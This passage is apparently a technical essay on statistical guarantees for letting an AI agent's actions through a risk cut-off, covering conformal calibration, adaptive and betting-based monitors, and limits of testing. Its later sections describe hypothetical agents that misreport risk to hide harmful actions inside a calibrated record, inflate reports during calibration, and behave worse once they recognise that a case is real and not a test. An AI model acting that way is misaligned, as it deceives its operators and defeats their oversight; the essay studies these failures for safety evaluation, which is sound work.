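Rossellini and colleagues offer a way to test the agent's original numbers, even if they vary continuously, by settling for a weaker measure. Their Cutoff Calibration Error looks at every interval I of reports and takes the largest value of

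| E[(Y − p) · 1{p ∈ I}] |,

which is the average gap between label and report inside the interval, multiplied by the share of actions that fall there. Narrow intervals thus count for little. If the error is 0.01, the reports in an interval that holds 10% of actions can be off by up to 10 points on average.

This measure suits an operator who releases everything below a cut-off. If it is small, she would gain little by adjusting the reported probabilities in any way that keeps their order. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) shows that extending the measure to adjustments that change the order makes it much slower to estimate, and proposes a replacement that covers every adjustment. But even for the original measure, Rossellini and colleagues' bound on the estimation error is about 70 percentage points with 1,000 labels and δ = 0.1, and reducing it to one point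 takes nearly five million labels. The constants in the proof can probably be improved a lot, but for now binning gives a more usable guarantee.

### What a correction cannot repair

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling adjust the log odds of a reported probability p, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are negative when p is below one half and positive when it is above. Temperature scaling divides the log odds by a positive number T. Platt scaling multiplies them by one number and adds another. The operator fits these numbers to her calibration set. As long as the multiplier is positive, a higher report gets a higher corrected value.

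Shen proves that no strictly increasing correction can change the trade-off between how much an operator releases and how much of it is unsafe. If g is the correction, a stated number p is at or below a cut-off λ exactly when g(p) ≤ g(λ), so any set of actions she could release with a cut-off on the corrected numbers, she could already release with a cut-off on the raw ones. For example, correcting the invented reporter's 0.01, 0.03 and 0.10 to the true shares of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.09 leaves the same three choices: release 8,000 actions at a risk of 1.0%, 9,500 at 1.6%, or all 10,000 at 2.0%.

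Corrections that merge different reported probabilities into one value can leave an operator with fewer cut-offs to choose from. In Shen's experiment, isotonic regression, which fits the best non-decreasing step function to the data, cut the number of distinct levels from about 20 to about 5 on average, and to one in the worst cases. To keep the finer choice of cut-offs, an operator can use the raw report to decide which actions to release and still read the corrected number as the probability.

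Shen's other result concerns reports that all lie on the wrong side of one half. Suppose an agent states p below 0.5 for every action in a set of hard cases, and 70% of them prove unsafe. The log-odds of each p are negative, and dividing them by a positive T keeps them negative, so every corrected report stays below 0.5. At best, a very large T raises every report towards 0.5, which still leaves a gap of 20 points.

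Shen observed the opposite case, in which models were nearly always confident and mostly wrong. In 8 of the 22 pairs of model and question set, the fitted T reached the largest value allowed. Qwen2.5-0.5B answered 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly, so temperature scaling could not bring its calibration error below 0.276, and the result was 0.283. Platt scaling can do better because the number it adds can move reports across one half. For Gemma3-1B on the science questions, the error fell from 0.687 to 0.262 with temperature scaling and to 0.030 with Platt scaling. However, the model's AUROC was 0.516, so even after Platt scaling its confidence was almost no use for telling right answers from wrong ones.

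This limit seldom matters for an agent doing ordinary work, because far fewer than half of its actions are unsafe. It matters more when the calibration set consists mainly of attacks or other cases designed to cause harm.

### The risk of a single action

The strongest guarantee concerns an action's risk given x, where x is everything on record about the action: the command, the files it touches, the user's request and the state of the machine. Many actions can share a reported risk of 0.03, but an x this detailed usually won't recur.

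Suppose a method tries to keep this promise by either clearing an action as safe or declining to clear it. For each action x and every possible data source, it must wrongly clear x at most 5% of the time if x is unsafe. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, shows that such a method can clear almost any new action at most 5% of the time, even if every action is in fact safe. An operator could do as well by ignoring the data and clearing 5% of actions at random.

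Suppose the method clears some harmless command 50% of the time. Now suppose that this exact command is unsafe and nothing else has changed. The command isn't in the calibration set, so the data are the same and the method still clears it half the time, which makes its error rate on that command 50% instead of 5%. A method can avoid this only by clearing hardly anything. Vovk's result builds on a lemma from Lei and Wasserman (2012). Their paper, *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, proves the same kind of impossibility for predictions of a continuous quantity.

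*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) shows that intervals for an action's risk must be wide even if they only have to be correct on average over new actions. For example, if the true risk is 3% for every action, intervals with 95% confidence must be at least 30 percentage points wide on average, however many labels are available. This is because, when no x repeats, the data look the same whether every action has a 3% risk or 95% of actions are harmless and the other 5% have a 60% risk. An interval that has to be valid in both cases cannot be confined to values near 3%.

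If the same command comes up thousands of times in the same circumstances, the operator can count how often it did harm. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when there is a fixed, finite number of kinds of case, intervals for the risk of each kind shrink towards zero width as labels accumulate. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) shows that with n labelled cases and M equally common kinds, informative intervals are possible if M is well below n² and impossible if it is well above. The limit depends on n² because the useful evidence comes from repeats, and n cases contain about n²/2 pairs that might match. With 1,000 labels the limit is around a million kinds, but the intervals become wide long before that because their smallest possible width grows with the fourth root of M.

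If an agent mostly runs a few hundred routine commands in standard settings, such guarantees may therefore be achievable for those commands, but not for an unusual command on an unfamiliar machine, where an operator would most want one.

All these results allow risk to vary with x in any way. If similar actions had similar risks, and someone knew how similar, past cases could be used to estimate the new action's risk, and the intervals could be narrower. This assumption is doubtful for shell commands. `rm -rf build/*` empties a build folder, while `rm -rf build /*`, with one extra space, tries to delete everything on the machine. An operator may still assume that risk varies smoothly with some better description of the action, but the guarantee then depends on something her data cannot confirm.

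### Guarantees for groups of actions

A guarantee for groups of actions falls between one for the average over all actions and one for a single action. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) shows that almost nothing is gained by requiring the same error rate in every group that makes up at least, say, 10% of cases, without naming the groups in advance. A method with an overall error rate of 0.5% automatically has a rate of at most 5% in every such group, even if all its errors fall in one group. For predictions of a continuous quantity, the paper proves that essentially no method can beat this crude solution, because there are too many possible groups, including the one that consists of exactly the cases the method gets wrong.

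Vovk proves that the conformal guarantee does hold within categories if the operator fixes them beforehand and calibrates each one separately. He illustrates the need for this with a predictor that has a 5% error rate overall but errs for 10% of men and 0% of women. The rank rule for cut-offs gives the same type of guarantee, with the label as the category, because it uses only the unsafe actions.

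Groups can also overlap. Barber and colleagues give a method that handles a family of groups, such as all sets of cases within some distance of a given case, as long as the family is simple compared with the amount of data. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) also lists the option of replacing groups with a chosen class of weighting functions.

*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) applies that option to language models. The system samples several answers to a prompt and keeps a set that should contain at least one correct answer, using a threshold that depends on features of the prompt. In simulations with a target error rate of 10%, a single threshold for all prompts failed too often on hard prompts and was too conservative on easy ones, while the varying threshold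 stayed near the target at every level of difficulty. But the high-probability version of the guarantee bounds only the average error rate over prompts, so it does not rule out a higher rate on hard ones.

### How an overall budget can hide a dangerous field

Rahman and colleagues studied tool calls in which an attacker's text can change a field against the user's wishes. A limit on the overall rate of these violations can allow a much higher rate in one group of fields, so it matters which groups have their own limit. Suppose an agent fills in 10,000 fields, of which 500 are payment accounts, and the operator keeps violations to 1% overall. That allows 100 violations, and if all of them are in payment accounts, the failure rate there is 100/500, or 20%.

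If a kind of field makes up a share q of all fields, an overall budget of α allows a violation rate of up to α/q in that kind. An operator can't tell from the overall figures whether violations are concentrated this way. Rahman and colleagues construct pairs of data sources with identical scores and overall violation rates, where one source has all its violations in message bodies and the other has them all in the sensitive field. An operator who sees only the totals has to plan for the worse source, so she must shrink her overall budget to αq to hold the sensitive field to α. To keep payment accounts at 1%, she would need an overall budget of 0.05%.

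Conformal risk control needs at least 1,999 labelled fields for a budget of 0.05%, of which about 100 would be payment accounts. Calibrating the accounts separately at 1% needs 99 of them, so both approaches need about the same number of sensitive examples. The advantage of separate calibration is that the strict limit no longer applies to message bodies. In Rahman and colleagues' tests, single overall budgets that gave sensitive fields more weight either let violations in target fields exceed the 1% limit, in one case reaching 21.2%, or blocked so much that one model completed only 0.4% of its tasks.

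Separate budgets can also leave more tasks unfinished. Without any defence, attacks succeeded in 39.7% of runs and the agents completed 35.1% of their tasks, averaged over six models. With a score that a real operator could compute, a single overall budget of 10% reduced these figures to 6.0% and 27.4%. With the same score, separate and much stricter budgets for the sensitive fields stopped every attack, but the agents completed only 9.9% of tasks, or 25.2% if the system restored a trusted value instead of rejecting the call. Some of that loss is due to the budgets being stricter, not just separate. The completion figures come from replaying recorded runs, so they do not show how an agent would adapt after a block.

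Guarantees remain weakest for rare groups. Rahman and colleagues had only about 91 credential fields, such as passwords, even after pooling all six models. With no violations, a high-probability certificate of 1% at δ = 0.05 needs about 300 fields, while 91 support a certificate of about 3%. The researchers pooled credentials with targets and commands, which brings back the original problem on a smaller scale. If credentials were 5% of that pool, a pooled budget of 1% would again allow a 20% failure rate among credentials.

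The same dilution can happen within one kind of field. The budget counts all payment accounts, including those that no attacker tried to change. This made little difference in the benchmarks, where attackers tried to change between 85% and 94% of the target fields. In ordinary use, perhaps one payment in a hundred would be under attack, and a system could then meet a 1% budget even if every attack succeeded. Rahman and colleagues show that an operator can avoid this by calibrating on attacked fields alone, much as the rank rule uses only unsafe actions, but this requires a labelled set of attacks that resemble future ones.

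Each further division increases the number of labels needed. Rahman and colleagues distinguish six kinds of field. An operator who wanted calibrated probabilities within each kind, with ten bins per kind, would need labels for 60 bins. By Gupta and Ramdas's formula, an error bound of one percentage point in all 60 at δ = 0.1 would take about 2.1 million labels, even if the cases were spread evenly across the bins.

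## View two: correct errors as they arrive, whatever the data

The guarantees so far require the agent's next action to resemble cases the operator has already labelled. On the second view, she can drop that assumption by moving the cut-off after each error, so that average harm ends up near her budget. This works for any sequence of actions, even one chosen by an adversary who knows the method. But the guarantee covers the average over many actions and implies little about the next one. A good long-run record is also weaker evidence about the agent than it looks, because a forecaster can build one without knowing anything.

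### Moving the cut-off after each error

The best-known rule comes from Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. They wanted ranges for quantities such as tomorrow's stock volatility to contain the true value on a set share of days. Their method, adaptive conformal inference (ACI), widens the range after a miss and narrows it slightly after a hit. Applied to an agent's reports, the update is

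λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + γ(α − Lₜ),

where Lₜ is 1 if the operator released action t and it proved unsafe, and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 1% and γ = 0.01, each round without an unsafe release raises the cut-off by 0.0001, and each unsafe release lowers it by 0.0099. It takes 99 quiet rounds to make up for one unsafe release.

The guarantee comes from adding up the updates. After T rounds, the cut-off has moved by γ times the difference between αT and the number of unsafe releases. It can't fall far below zero, because at a negative cut-off the operator releases nothing and the cut-off starts to rise again. So the number of unsafe releases can't be much above αT. In its general form, the bound on the gap between the average error and the target is

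(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT),

where α₁, between 0 and 1, is the starting value of the parameter that the method adjusts. With γ = 0.01 and T = 10,000, the gap is at most about one percentage point. The argument is pure algebra, so it holds for every sequence.

If the budget is 1%, a gap of one percentage point equals the whole budget. Starting with a strict cut-off gives a tighter bound. With λ₁ = 0.01, the same calculation allows at most 101 unsafe releases in 10,000 rounds. As in conformal risk control, the bound limits unsafe releases as a share of all proposed actions, not of released ones.

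Gibbs and Candès tested their method on daily stock prices with a target error rate of 10%. They show results for four stocks, which they chose from twelve because a fixed rule clearly failed on them. For Fannie Mae, the fixed rule failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive rule's error rate stayed near 10%. But each day's volatility is known by the next day, whereas an agent's operator may wait months to learn whether an action caused harm.

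### What a long-run average permits

Suppose that an agent takes 9,900 harmless actions and then 100 disastrous ones, and reports p = 0.01 for all of them. With α = 1%, γ = 0.01 and λ₁ = 0.01, the harmless actions raise the cut-off from 0.01 to 1.00. Each disaster then lowers it by 0.0099, but it is still just under 0.02 at the last one, so the operator releases all 100. Her average loss over the 10,000 rounds is exactly 1%, which meets the guarantee.

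Because of the quiet period, the rule can also allow actions despite the agent's warnings. If the agent had honestly reported p = 0.50 for the disasters, the operator would still have released the first 51.

She can limit the damage by capping the cut-off. If she never lets it rise above 0.05, at most six actions can be released during a run of disasters before the cut-off drops below zero. The upper bound on the average still holds, because a cap only makes the rule stricter. But this assumes that each label arrives before the next action. If labels arrive 50 actions late, 50 disasters can get through before the cut-off moves.

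Holding the average close to its target also has a drawback when nothing is wrong. If 10,000 released actions each carry an independent 1% risk, the number of unsafe ones typically varies by about 10 either way by chance. A rule that holds the total closer to 100 than this has to loosen after good luck and tighten after bad luck, although the risk hasn't changed. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, find when this starts to matter. Suppose a method must keep its average error within a constant times T^(−β) of the target on every sequence. If β is at most 1/2, it can do so and still match ordinary conformal prediction on i.i.d. data, up to a constant factor. If β is larger, its total disagreement with an ideal rule grows at least as fast as T^β. The fixed-step update has β = 1, so the disagreement grows in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose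 using the ordinary conformal cut-off and overriding it only when the running total is about to break the limit.

A follow-up to the original method, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), also bounds the error over shorter stretches. That bound depends on how quickly the best setting drifts, and it limits the error rate only if the error rate changes smoothly with the setting. It helps least when actions switch suddenly from harmless to disastrous.

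### Betting against an unsafe cut-off

An operator can wait for evidence that a cut-off is safe before she uses it, instead of steering an average. She will want to check the evidence every day, but if she recomputes an ordinary confidence limit, such as a Clopper–Pearson bound, each morning and acts on the first good result, her chance of a false certificate is higher than δ. Anytime-valid methods keep that chance at or below δ however often she looks.

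The usual way to build one is to bet against the claim that the cut-off is unsafe, meaning that the risk among actions with p ≤ λ is at least α. The operator starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. For each labelled action with p ≤ λ, she multiplies her wealth by

1 − b(Y − α),

where b is a stake that she sets before she learns Y. A safe action multiplies her wealth by 1 + bα, and an unsafe one multiplies it by 1 − b(1 − α). If the risk of each action, given everything that came before, really is α or more, she can't expect to gain from any bet. Ville's inequality then limits her chance of ever reaching a wealth of 1/δ to at most δ. In the same way, a gambler who enters a fair casino with $1 has at most a 5% chance of ever holding $20. If her wealth does reach 20, she can reject the claim that the cut-off is unsafe, with δ = 0.05.

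With a budget of 1% and a stake of about 0.5, her wealth reaches 20 after about 600 safe actions in a row, and one unsafe action halves it. If 0.5% of the actions below the cut-off are unsafe, she needs about 1,900 labelled actions on average to reach 20. With the largest stake that keeps her wealth from going negative, 1/(1 − α), she would reach 20 after 299 safe actions in a row, but a single unsafe action would leave her with nothing.

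The actions don't have to be exchangeable, because the argument only needs the risk to be at least α at each step. For i.i.d. data, *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives a version of conformal risk control that is valid at all sample sizes at once, but it needs more data for the same cut-off. Bets can also test the stated probabilities. If the stated probability p is right, multiplying wealth by 1 + b(Y − p) gives no expected gain, so growing wealth is evidence that the agent understates its risks. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) describes an anytime-valid monitor for lending models that tracks whether their stated log odds are spread out correctly, whatever the overall default rate.

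### Conformal Selective Acting

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, build a complete release system from betting. In their running example, a hospital's question-answering model may fail a rule-based check on at most 5% of the answers it releases, and the hospital can't pool its data with other hospitals or wait for a good quarterly average. The system runs a separate bet on each of 15 cut-offs and uses the loosest one that has passed. Because it tests 15 cut-offs at once, it sets a higher bar for each bet, 600 instead of 20 at δ = 0.05. This raises the number of actions in the earlier example from 1,900 to about 4,100.

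The proof needs several assumptions. An automatic checker must label every answer, including those the system holds back. The model and its scores may change between rounds but not within one. Loosening the cut-off must never lower the risk. Most importantly, a cut-off that has become safe must stay safe. The basic version never withdraws a certificate, so an agent certified after 9,900 harmless actions could then take any number of disastrous ones and remain certified. Khosravi and Huo also describe a version that cancels all certificates on a fixed schedule, but certifying a cut-off again then takes about 100 to 400 rounds.

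Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the share of failures among released answers stays at all times below the budget α plus a margin that shrinks as more answers are released. In the experiments, which tested budgets from 5% to 40%, the margin was 1.2 to 3.0 percentage points. A margin of that size would be larger than a budget of 1%.

The measured results were better than the theorem guarantees. Across 480 simulated streams of medical, legal, financial, scientific and mathematical questions, the failure rate never exceeded the budget. In the main comparison, the system released between 29% and 72% of answers, depending on the subject. It also stayed within budget in 100 runs built from models that the researchers retrained between rounds. The score measured agreement among several sampled answers to the same question, so these results don't show how well a stated probability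 would work.

The researchers then reordered two sets of questions in 16 ways designed to cause trouble:

| Method | Orderings that went over budget | Orderings with nothing released |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal Selective Acting | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Conformal risk control | 4 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 15 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Release everything | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

According to the paper's abstract, the system released answers in every setting, but it released none in 9 of these 16 settings. The comparison also puts the adaptive method at a disadvantage, because the method does not guarantee control of the share of failures among released answers at every moment.

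### Moving to a new task

Kotte tested what happens when a model moves to a different dataset without recalibration. For example, a system calibrated on extracting names from news articles had to extract them from social media posts. Each of the 16 transfers had a target error rate of 10% among released outputs. A fixed cut-off missed the target on 14 of them, and so did an adaptive update at each of seven step sizes. An anytime-valid monitor never exceeded the target, because it couldn't certify a cut-off on any of the 16. On easier streams, where the target was achievable, it released 65% to 97% of outputs.

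After the transfers, the models were wrong on 40% to 84% of the new cases, so any valid method had to hold back at least a third of the outputs, and over 80% in the worst case. The adaptive update also steers released errors towards 10% of all outputs, not 10% of released outputs. If it releases only a fifth of all outputs, half of those can be wrong.

The adaptive results may also have a simpler cause. In Kotte's set-up a higher threshold is stricter, but the update printed in the paper lowers the threshold after errors. If the code does the same, each error made the system more permissive. The figures are consistent with this. When the data moved from news to social media, the smallest model held back 1% of outputs and was wrong on 53% of the rest. Under Gibbs and Candès's bound, released errors would have stayed below about 30% of all outputs, even over a stream of only 500. The experiment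 is therefore weak evidence against their method, although correcting the update would not remove the mismatch between the two quantities.

Kotte also proves that no method that sees labels only for the outputs it releases can guarantee a limit on the share of errors among them against an adversary. The adversary can make the first released output wrong, which puts the share at 100%. The same strategy defeats a method that sees every label, since the method still has to decide before the next label arrives. Labels for held-back outputs, which Kotte concludes the operator needs, therefore help her notice when a threshold has become safe but don't provide the guarantee. The monitor certifies the average risk so far of outputs that pass a given threshold. To rely on that threshold for the next output, the operator has to assume that the future will resemble the past to some degree.

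### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

The methods above use the agent's reports to decide what to release. An operator might also record the reports over time and trust the agent more if they are calibrated. In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid supported this idea by showing that a forecaster who states the true probabilities will pass a calibration test with high probability, whatever those probabilities are (recounted in *Testable Forecasts*, Pomatto 2019). But in 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster who knows nothing about those probabilities can also pass the test.

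Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, give a simple example for a weaker test, which requires only that the average report match the overall share of unsafe actions. The forecaster compares the sum of its past reports with the number of unsafe actions so far. It reports 1 if the sum is lower, 0 if the sum is higher, and 0.5 if the two are equal. The difference never exceeds 0.5, so after 1,000 actions the average report is within 0.0005 of the true share, but the individual reports are useless for judging whether a particular action is safe.

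A calibration test is harder to cheat because it checks each reported value separately. No deterministic forecasting rule can pass it on every sequence of outcomes. An adversary who knows the rule can make an action safe whenever the reported probability of safety is below 0.5, and unsafe otherwise. The forecaster therefore has to randomise its reports so the adversary can't predict them exactly.

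A simple version of the strategy uses whole percentages. For each percentage, the forecaster keeps a balance, which is the number of unsafe actions that received that percentage minus the number expected at that percentage. The balance at 0% can't be negative, and the balance at 100% can't be positive. So there is either a percentage with a balance of zero, which the forecaster can safely use, or a pair of neighbouring percentages where the lower has a positive balance and the upper a negative one.

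Suppose the balance is +4 at 2% and −4 at 3%, and the forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose which probability to report. If the next action is unsafe, either the balance at 2% gets worse by 0.98 or the balance at 3% improves by 0.97. If the action is safe, either the balance at 2% improves by 0.02 or the balance at 3% gets worse by 0.03. Either way, the expected damage is only 0.005. When the two balances differ in size, a weighted coin has the same effect. In the long run, the calibration error is at most about the spacing between the allowed reports.

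If 2% of an agent's actions are unsafe, this strategy ends up reporting close to 2% for every action. These reports are as useless for picking out unsafe actions as those of the base-rate reporter described earlier.

Olszewski and Sandroni prove that better tests of the same general type don't solve the problem. Their theorem covers any test that uses only the reports and outcomes so far and that, with probability at least 1 − ε, passes a forecaster who states the true probabilities. A forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the outcomes can pass any such test with probability as close to 1 − ε as desired, on every sequence of outcomes.

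The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. If nature had to reveal its probabilities first, the forecaster could state them and pass. The minimax theorem implies that the forecaster can do almost as well moving first if both sides can randomise, so one random strategy must work against everything nature could do. The theorem only shows that this strategy exists, and it may be hard to compute for a complicated test.

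This result limits what an operator can learn about the agent's knowledge, and it also applies to betting tests of the stated probabilities. It doesn't affect certificates for a cut-off, which depend on how often released actions prove unsafe, not on whether the agent understands why.

### Tests that ignorance cannot pass

Some tests do expose ignorant forecasters. Dekel and Feinberg found one in 2006, and Olszewski and Sandroni constructed another soon after. Both require the forecaster to give, at the start, a probability for every action after every possible history. For 20 actions, that is 1,048,575 probabilities, which a human expert could hardly supply. An operator with a frozen copy of an AI model could in principle query it about histories that never happened, but the number of possible histories doubles with every action.

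Even a complete theory doesn't help expose an ignorant forecaster within a fixed time. In *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (2008), Olszewski and Sandroni show that such a forecaster can, with high probability, avoid rejection for any number of rounds chosen in advance. This holds for every test that reliably accepts the truth, including those that eventually expose ignorance. An operator with a finite number of labels can therefore never be sure of catching an ignorant forecaster. The result holds even when everyone knows that the outcomes are exchangeable.

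A test can be made harder to cheat if it doesn't have to accept every honest forecaster. Olszewski and Sandroni give a test that rejects theories whose probabilities stay too close to 50%. To pass, a forecaster must also have given the actual outcomes at least K times the probability that a fair coin would give them. Pomatto shows that tests of this kind, which compare the forecaster's predictions with those of a well-chosen benchmark, are the hardest to cheat for a given sample size and a given chance of rejecting a real expert.

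The restriction on theories is essential. Pomatto shows that without it, a forecaster can beat any fixed benchmark by picking one possible history at random, declaring it impossible and spreading its probability over all the others. This gives every other history a slightly higher probability than the benchmark does. If a test requires only that the forecaster assign a higher probability than the benchmark to what happened, then with ten yes-or-no outcomes this strategy passes at least 1,023 times out of 1,024.

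For rare harms, the natural benchmark is the base rate. An operator could require the agent's reports to assign the actual outcomes 20 times the probability that a constant report of 2% would. If each action has a 2% risk and the agent knows nothing that distinguishes one action from another, its chance of ever passing is at most 5%, by Ville's inequality. The reporter in the table from the first section, whose reports carry some information, would pass after roughly 400 labelled actions on average. The drawback is that an honest agent also fails if nobody could have foreseen which actions would do harm.

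### Repairing a record

An agent that knows the risks may still have a reason to misreport them. Suppose it honestly reports p = 0.10 for 400 actions. About 40 should prove unsafe, but by luck only 31 do. It then proposes ten actions that it knows will do harm. If it honestly reports p = 1 for these, its expected calibration error is about 0.022, all of it due to luck in the first 400. If it reports p = 0.10 instead, 41 of the 410 actions in that group are unsafe, which is exactly 10%, so the calibration error is zero. An operator who releases actions reported at 0.10 or below would also release all ten harmful ones.

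A calibration measure is truthful if a forecaster can't do much better than by reporting what it believes. In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024), Haghtalab and colleagues found that all existing measures for sequences of forecasts fall far short of this. On some simple sequences, an honest forecaster's total error grows with the number of rounds, while a strategic forecaster's stays close to zero. They propose a measure that scores a random subset of the rounds. A forecaster can adjust its reports to cancel bad luck over the whole record, but the cancellation is imperfect on the scored rounds because it doesn't know which rounds will count. Under this measure, honest reports come within a constant factor of the best possible score.

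In *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025), Qiao and Zhao seek a calibration measure that encourages honest forecasts and whose low error also ensures that people who act on the forecasts have little to regret. Their measure does both when outcomes are independent of one another, but they prove that no measure that scores perfect forecasts well can do both in every setting. An operator who doesn't need a calibration measure can use a proper scoring rule, which gives honest reports the best expected score.

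An operator who has only the good record, with 41 unsafe actions among 410 reports of 10%, can conclude that the agent didn't understate the risk of that group as a whole, but not whether it reported honestly, knew only the base rate, or hid ten disasters among ordinary actions. Comparing the full set of reports with the base rate would help her detect an agent that knows only the base rate. To find hidden disasters, she would have to examine each unsafe action and ask whether the agent could have foreseen the harm. The record also covers only the period when it was collected, and the agent may have known then that someone was scoring its reports.

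## View three: testing cannot certify a reporter that recognises tests

If an agent misreports its risks in the same way everywhere, its reports are less useful, but a certificate for a cut-off remains valid. The certificate fails when the agent's reports or actions differ between the calibration set and real use. An agent might state p = 0.20 for a risky deletion in a test and 0.01 for the same deletion in use. It might also report the same way but choose riskier commands when nobody is testing it. Overstating risks in tests can also make the cut-off unsafe. If the agent adds 20 percentage points to every report during calibration, the operator will find that actions with reports up to about 0.21 fit a budget of 1%. If it then reports honestly in use, her cut-off releases actions with a one-in-five chance of harm.

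The agent may act differently without intending to, because real tasks are longer or messier than test tasks, and the effect on the certificate is the same.

### How far the risk can rise

The damage depends on how much calibration and use differ. Each produces pairs of a report and a harm label. Write P_cal for the probability of an event in calibration and P_use for its probability in use. The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the two for any event A:

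TV = max over A of | P_use(A) − P_cal(A) |.

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. It is also the smallest share of cases that must change to turn one distribution into the other.

One possible event is that the operator releases an action and it proves unsafe. Its probability in use can exceed its probability in calibration by at most TV. If the certificate keeps it at or below α in calibration, then

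P_use(released and Y = 1) ≤ α + TV.

This also holds for a cut-off computed from the calibration set, because the new action is drawn separately. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) proves the same bound for conformal prediction sets. Only differences in reports and labels affect the bound. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) makes a similar point about its own bound, which uses the distance between prediction errors. That distance can be much smaller than the distance between the raw data. Real tasks can therefore look quite unlike test tasks without weakening the certificate, as long as the reports and labels are much the same.

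Suppose an operator has certified a cut-off at α = 1%. In use, the agent recognises 10% of cases as real, and in 30% of those it takes an unsafe action with a report low enough for release. In the other 90% it behaves as it did in the tests. The true risk is then up to

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%.

The total variation distance is at most 10%, so the bound allows a risk of up to 11%. In the worst case, where every recognised case ends in an unsafe release, the risk would be 10.9%. Adding a million test cases to the calibration set would give the operator a more precise estimate of the 1% risk in tests, but would not reveal the problem.

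Selective risk, the unsafe share of released actions, can rise much further. Suppose her cut-off releases only 10% of actions in tests, and 1% of those released are unsafe. In use, released actions from the unrecognised cases make up 9% of all actions. If the agent gives low reports in all the recognised cases, those cases add another 10%. More than half of the released actions then come from recognised cases, and the selective risk is about 16%.

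The operator usually can't measure the distance. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls estimating it impractical for anyone who doesn't know the two probability densities, and develops substitutes that use unlabelled data. Unlabelled reports from use would show whether the agent had started to report lower risks, but not whether it was doing more harm while its reports stayed the same. With enough labels from use, the operator could detect that too, but she could then calibrate on those labels directly.

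### When tests rarely contain the cue

Some test cases may look real to the agent, which gives the operator a chance to see how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates that chance, assuming that a cue that changes the model's behaviour appears in a share ε of test cases and a larger share δ of real ones. If ε is 0.1%, the cue takes 1,000 tests on average to appear, and the operator needs 2,996 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

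The agent in the example does harm in only 30% of the cases it recognises, so it takes about 10,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing this harm at least once. By then the ordinary 1% risk may have produced about 100 unsafe releases, so one more would not stand out.

An operator who never sees the cue can't estimate the risk in use. Imagine two agents that behave identically in tests, one with a risk in use of 1% and the other of 3.9%. Any estimate based on the tests has the same distribution for both, so for at least one of them it is off by 1.45 percentage points or more on average. Srivastava proves a bound for m tests that may contain the cue now and then. For at least one of the two agents, the average error is at least

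(δG/4)(1 − ε)^m,

where G is the difference in harm rates between cases with and without the cue. When ε is zero this is half as strict as the simple argument. With ε = 0.1%, the bound is still more than a third of its starting value after 1,000 tests.

Choosing each test case based on earlier answers doesn't help testers in the worst case. Srivastava scatters the cue over all possible inputs as if at random, so every query has the same chance of hitting it. But a cue scattered this way is rare in use, so it adds little risk. For a cue to be rare in tests and common in use, real cases must contain something that testers don't know about or can't reproduce. Srivastava's most extreme construction works like a digital signature, which is easy to check and hard to forge. Every real case carries a valid signature, which the model checks and testers with realistic computing power can't produce.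 The construction assumes that testers can't run the model's check and have no recordings of real cases, since replaying one would set off the behaviour.

Srivastava's proposed way out is a probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Suppose a probe gives the right answer for 90% of the cases that the agent recognises as real and 90% of those it doesn't. If the agent recognises 10% of real cases, the probe flags 18% of them. The operator can correct for the probe's errors:

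(0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10.

She now knows, without any labels from use, that the agent recognises about 10% of cases, which limits the risk to about 11%. But she needs to know how accurate the probe is, which requires some cases where she knows whether the agent recognised its situation. Srivastava also gives a formula for the harm rate within the recognised cases, but it is biased and in this example would give about 17% on average instead of 30%.

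A model may also do well on tests because it has seen them before. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, asks what an evaluator can learn if the test cases may have been in the training data. An evaluator who sees only the model's outputs on the test set can evaluate it accurately only when nearly all cases come from a small set of possible inputs. A few more queries help for some natural kinds of task. An agent's tasks rarely form such a small set, so the operator needs calibration cases that are new to the model.

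### Two agents that no test can tell apart

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the sceptical argument in its most general form. Its theorem compares hypotheses about how an agent would behave in every possible interaction. One might be that the agent always avoids harm, and another that it avoids harm only when it sees signs of a test. If two hypotheses predict the same behaviour throughout a test, the results can't favour one over the other. Santos-Grueiro calls this normative indistinguishability.

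The theorem has three assumptions:

- Testers observe the agent in only a finite set of interactions.
- The agent can base its behaviour on signs of whether it is in a test.
- At least two hypotheses agree on everything in the tested set and disagree somewhere outside it.

The probability of a test transcript is the product of the probabilities of each of the tester's messages and each of the agent's replies. The tester's probabilities don't depend on which hypothesis is true, and the agent's are assumed to be the same under both. So every transcript is equally probable under both hypotheses, and no score or decision rule based on transcripts can distinguish them.

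The third assumption comes close to stating the conclusion. The proof doesn't require the agent to recognise tests, and it would apply equally to a bridge that engineers had tested only with light loads. Recognition matters because it makes the third assumption plausible for a capable model and because it defeats the usual remedy of adding test cases. Engineers can test the bridge with heavier loads, but more cases don't help if the agent recognises them as tests.

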